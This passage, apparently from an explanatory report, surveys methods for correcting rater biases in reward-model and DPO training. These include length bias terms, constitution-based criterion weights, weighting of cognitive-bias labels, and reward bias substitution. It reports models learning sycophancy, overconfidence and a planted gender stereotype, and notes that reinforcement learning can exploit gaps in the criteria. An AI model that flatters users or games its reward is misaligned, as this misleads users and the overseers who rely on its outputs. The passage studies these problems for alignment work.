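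This test was favourable because the simulated raters followed the same formula that the method assumes, and the signatures were unrelated to quality. The researchers also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real people. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by an average of 96 tokens (words or parts of words) and the larger model's by 68. The bias terms removed about half of the increase.

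No one knows the right length for these answers, so the researchers also checked how well each trained model predicted raters' choices on new pairs. After ordinary DPO, the smaller model's accuracy was 12.6 points higher when the responses differed in length than when they did not, which suggests that it had learned the raters' preference for longer responses. With the bias terms, the difference was 2 points or less. In the larger model, the difference fell from 9.5 points to between 3 and 5. A competing method with a fixed length penalty removed 77% to 89% of the added length but made the difference negative, which suggests that it overcorrected.

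Estimating one bias for all raters worked about as well for the trained model as estimating each rater's bias separately, because a language model has no information about who is judging and can learn only what raters have in common. The individual estimates are still useful for managing raters. In the simulation, they had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true biases, so a programme could use them to find people who need more training.

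### Changing the weight on one criterion

A developer can't give raters a bias term for a feature it has not thought of. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make it easier to discover such a feature by building the reward from named criteria:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

Each score is a language model's rating of the response on one criterion, and each w is the weight on that criterion. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published description of how the model should behave, into 329 criteria. They used 89 of these in their experiments, which involved no human raters, and fitted the weights to predict which responses language models preferred when guided by the constitution.

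For one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this weight and replace it with a penalty, whereas in an ordinary reward model the preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters. They then had the trained models rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for a type of text excluded from training. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

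Gaebler and colleagues also altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while models trained with the criteria changed little. One criterion covered treating people differently because of their gender, but none covered which gender benefited, so no weight could directly reward the stereotype.

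This approach can therefore block some biases in the labels that nobody has noticed. It fails if another criterion can stand in for the missing one. For example, if raters mistake confidence for quality, the weight on clarity might rise because confident answers tend to sound clear.

The experiments also used a mild form of optimisation, in which the models learned to imitate the highest-scoring answers from fixed sets. Reinforcement learning would let a model search for new answers that score well on the listed criteria but are poor in ways those criteria do not cover.

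### Giving doubtful comparisons less weight

Some biases come from faulty reasoning rather than a preference for a feature such as length. In one experiment, people read about a woman who had been a student activist, and most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of choices that look like errors of this kind. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the developer converts it into a weight:

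w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

The threshold t is the probability of bias at which the weight w falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With a threshold of 0.5 and k of 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias has a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability has 0.05. The reward model multiplies the difference in scores by w when it predicts the choice, so a label with a low weight has little effect on the scores. Because D depends on which answer the rater chose, a rater who avoids the error keeps nearly full weight.

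Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one. An ordinary reward model would score the biased answer 1.1 higher. With the weights above, the best fit scores the sound answer 2.6 higher. But if the detector confuses the two answers, the biased one scores 4.9 higher, so an unreliable detector can make the bias much worse than leaving it uncorrected.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two question sets, a model trained on these labels in the ordinary way answered correctly less than 2% of the time. A model trained with the weights answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. When five labels in six were biased, training with the weights gave 53.5% correct answers.

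These gains depended on the detector's accuracy. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse verdicts that were systematically backwards. After that correction, the detector identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of new pairs. For the 21 biases it detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share was at most 1 point higher.

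The experiment is good evidence that an accurate detector can make badly biased labels usable, but much of the improvement may come from replacing the raters' choices with the detector's. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights, but not with training on the detector's choices alone. Every pair also contained a known correct answer. On ordinary preference pairs, the detector might treat a genuine preference as an error. The researchers acknowledge that overriding people's stated choices risks paternalism.

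### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make the model worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one version of this problem reward bias substitution. When a developer stops rewarding one feature, training pushes the model toward another that tends to accompany it. This can happen when features are correlated and each is partly a sign of quality. For example, qualifications such as "this may not apply to you" add length, so a penalty on length also discourages caution.

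The researchers trained a small language model with a length penalty set to one of three strengths, including zero, and repeated each run four times. Average response length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Over the same range, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have thought the correction had worked.

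The runs without a penalty show that the penalty caused these changes. The pursuit of confidence may not have caused all of the loss in accuracy, though, since shorter answers may also leave a model less room to work out an answer. The model did not become significantly more sycophantic. That was a plausible risk, because the researchers had found that responses siding with a user at fault were about 125 characters shorter than others, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

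They also prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of responses can distinguish substitution from success in every case, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. The effect of a correction also depends on what the language model writes. For example, penalising length would make a language model more overconfident if its short answers are more overconfident than its long ones, but not if they are equally cautious. The reward model and its test scores are the same in both cases.

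The developer therefore has to compare answers from a model trained with the correction and one trained without it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with quality. A short training run or best-of-N sampling is enough for the comparison, preferably with two different starting models.

| Quality of answers | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
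|---|---|---|
| Improves | The correction worked. | The correction helped but had a side effect. |
| Stays the same | The correction made no useful difference. | The bias moved, with no benefit. |
| Falls | The developer overcorrected. | The bias moved and did harm. |

None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence to place it in the top left cell, though 12 did improve the trained model's answers. The developers of those 12 had not reported what happened to a stated list of other features.

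None of the four methods described above has been shown to avoid this problem. A penalty for agreement fixes how often a model agrees, but training could still make its corrections more flattering. When only one of two planted biases was named, BA-DPO removed only part of that bias and left the other in the trained model. Ferrara and colleagues also saw substitution with the competing length penalty. At its published strength, the penalty cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, from 62% with ordinary DPO to 70%. They argue that naming the feature avoids this, but their main results do not show whether correcting length with BA-DPO changed formatting.

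With named criteria, fewer features escape the developer's notice. Gaebler and colleagues found that changing a model's political lean had little effect on how harmful its answers were, but rewarding helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal. Horter and colleagues found no significant loss on a test of truthfulness, although they did not report changes in length or expressed confidence. Their method reduces the weight of whole comparisons instead of penalising a feature. This may make substitution less likely, but nobody appears to have tested it.

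### How correction changes the tolerance

If a correction reliably removes a known share of a bias, the raters' tolerance can be looser:

largest tilt with correction = largest tilt without it / (1 − share removed)

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the developer will let agreement with mistaken users rise from 30% to 33%.

| Share of the tilt removed | Raters may choose the agreeing answer, at pressure 1 | At pressure 10 |
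|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 50.35% |
| Half | 56.9% | 50.7% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 51.7% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 53.5% |

Under strong pressure, even a correction that removes 90% of the tilt leaves little room for bias. The developer should measure the share of the tilt removed on its own labels, at the pressure it will use, and base the tolerance on the low end of the confidence interval. One version of BA-DPO removed 45% of the added length in the smaller model, with an interval from 35% to 55%. If a correction for agreement performed equally well, a cautious developer would assume it removes 35% of the tilt and, at a pressure of 1, tolerate raters choosing the agreeing answer up to 55.3% of the time. This limit is only a rough guide, because the published figure measures a change in the model's answers, not in the raters' log-odds.

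The limit on lost accuracy should stay the same. Raters who choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time reveal little about which answer is better, and subtracting their bias does not supply the missing information. Correcting a reward also does not reveal successful attacks that raters missed, so the limits for release decisions do not change.

A developer also shouldn't relax its standards for biases that nobody has named. It has no detector for them and can't estimate what share a correction would remove. They may still appear as errors on gold items, so the limit on those errors should be as strict as it would be without correction. The developer also needs experts to look for new faults in the corrected model's answers, because suppressing a known bias may have strengthened an untracked one.
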